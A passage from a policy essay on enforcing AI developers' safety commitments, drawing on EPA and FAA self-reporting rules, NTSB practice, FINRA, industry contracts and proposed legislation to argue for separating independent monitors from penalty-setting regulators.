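If a company has a 10% chance of having to pay a penalty when it stays silent, the discount for confessing must exceed 90% to make confessing worthwhile. If a monitor inside the company raises that chance to 60%, any discount above 40% is enough. Better monitoring therefore lets an enforcer keep a meaningful penalty for companies that confess.

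The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it. The agency can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. An enforcer of AI commitments could use the same approach for missed tests and faulty safeguards, but not for repeated or deliberate breaches. Illinois's text also protects honest mistakes by exempting reasonable, good-faith statements from its ban on misleading ones.

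### Keeping the monitor separate from the enforcer

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report safety problems, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

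The staff of an AI developer may also speak more freely to a monitor that cannot punish their employer. If the monitor could impose fines, the company would treat every interview as the start of a lawsuit. The monitor might also hesitate to mark a commitment "not met" if that decision would cost the company $600 million, or be too reluctant to drop an accusation it had made publicly. If a separate body decides on penalties, the evidence has to convince someone other than the monitor before the company is punished.

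The enforcer may ignore the monitor, as the directors did when they overruled the World Bank Group's ombudsman. American transport law partly addresses this risk. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot impose its recommendations. When it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

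An AI regulator could have a similar duty. It would receive every "not met" finding about a legally binding commitment, decide within 60 days whether to act, and publish its reasons. It should not be able to change the finding. It should collect its own evidence for any fine, so that employees who speak to the monitor do not automatically become witnesses against their company. There should be exceptions for deliberate lies to the monitor and for immediate dangers, and everyone should know about these exceptions before the first interview.

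### Proposals for a stronger enforcer

Rubio-Licht reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led industry standards body in a July 2026 essay. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Such a body could hire experts and update its rules faster than most governments. But FINRA gets much of its power from federal law, which requires firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI developer expelled from a voluntary body could keep releasing models, and a body funded by a few large companies would find it hard to expel one of them.

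Elon Musk has suggested that developers, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find or to go easy on each other. Their results would be useful evidence for an independent monitor, but competitors should not decide the penalty.

The FRONTIER Act would make developers admit outside evaluators, so a company could no longer end the inspections after a bad report. The duty would also apply to companies that have not pledged to admit them. The bill would improve monitoring but do little about failures unless it also required companies to act on them. Rubio-Licht argues that a company that fails should have to fix the model or not release it. Miranda Bogen wants a duty to fix faults, along with measurement standards and ways to report failed checks to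 people outside the company.

AI developers could put their shared commitments into a contract that lets an arbitrator order a company to keep them, as unions and clothing brands did in Bangladesh. This would not need a new law, and it would give each developer some assurance that its competitors were bound too. The contract could also let an independent monitor start a case, since companies may avoid accusing one another for fear of being accused themselves.

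A contract that lets competing AI developers enforce each other's safety commitments would face legal problems. American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for a loss, and a competitor would struggle to show what it lost when another company skipped a safety test. The contract should therefore rely mainly on orders to carry out the test or delay the release. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also violate antitrust law. They could reduce this risk by limiting the agreement to safety procedures and asking the Justice Department for its view in advance, but a broad agreement to slow development would probably need an exemption from Congress. The contract also would not bind companies that refuse to sign it.

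A public regulator can order a dangerous model off the market as well as fine its maker. The European Commission already has much of this authority. Illinois has a small version. The engrossed text charges large developers for the cost of running the law, but it gives the state's emergency management agency no general right to inspect them. A regulator would need that right, technical staff and the power to pause a release while it examined the evidence. The company should be able to challenge such an order in court within days, since a mistaken one could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

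The main obstacle in the United States is political. Rubio-Licht points out that the Trump administration does not accept that AI poses the risks its developers describe. A regulator under such an administration might rarely use its powers, and companies could cite its inaction as proof that they had kept their commitments. An independent monitor should therefore keep the right to publish its findings even when the regulator does not act.
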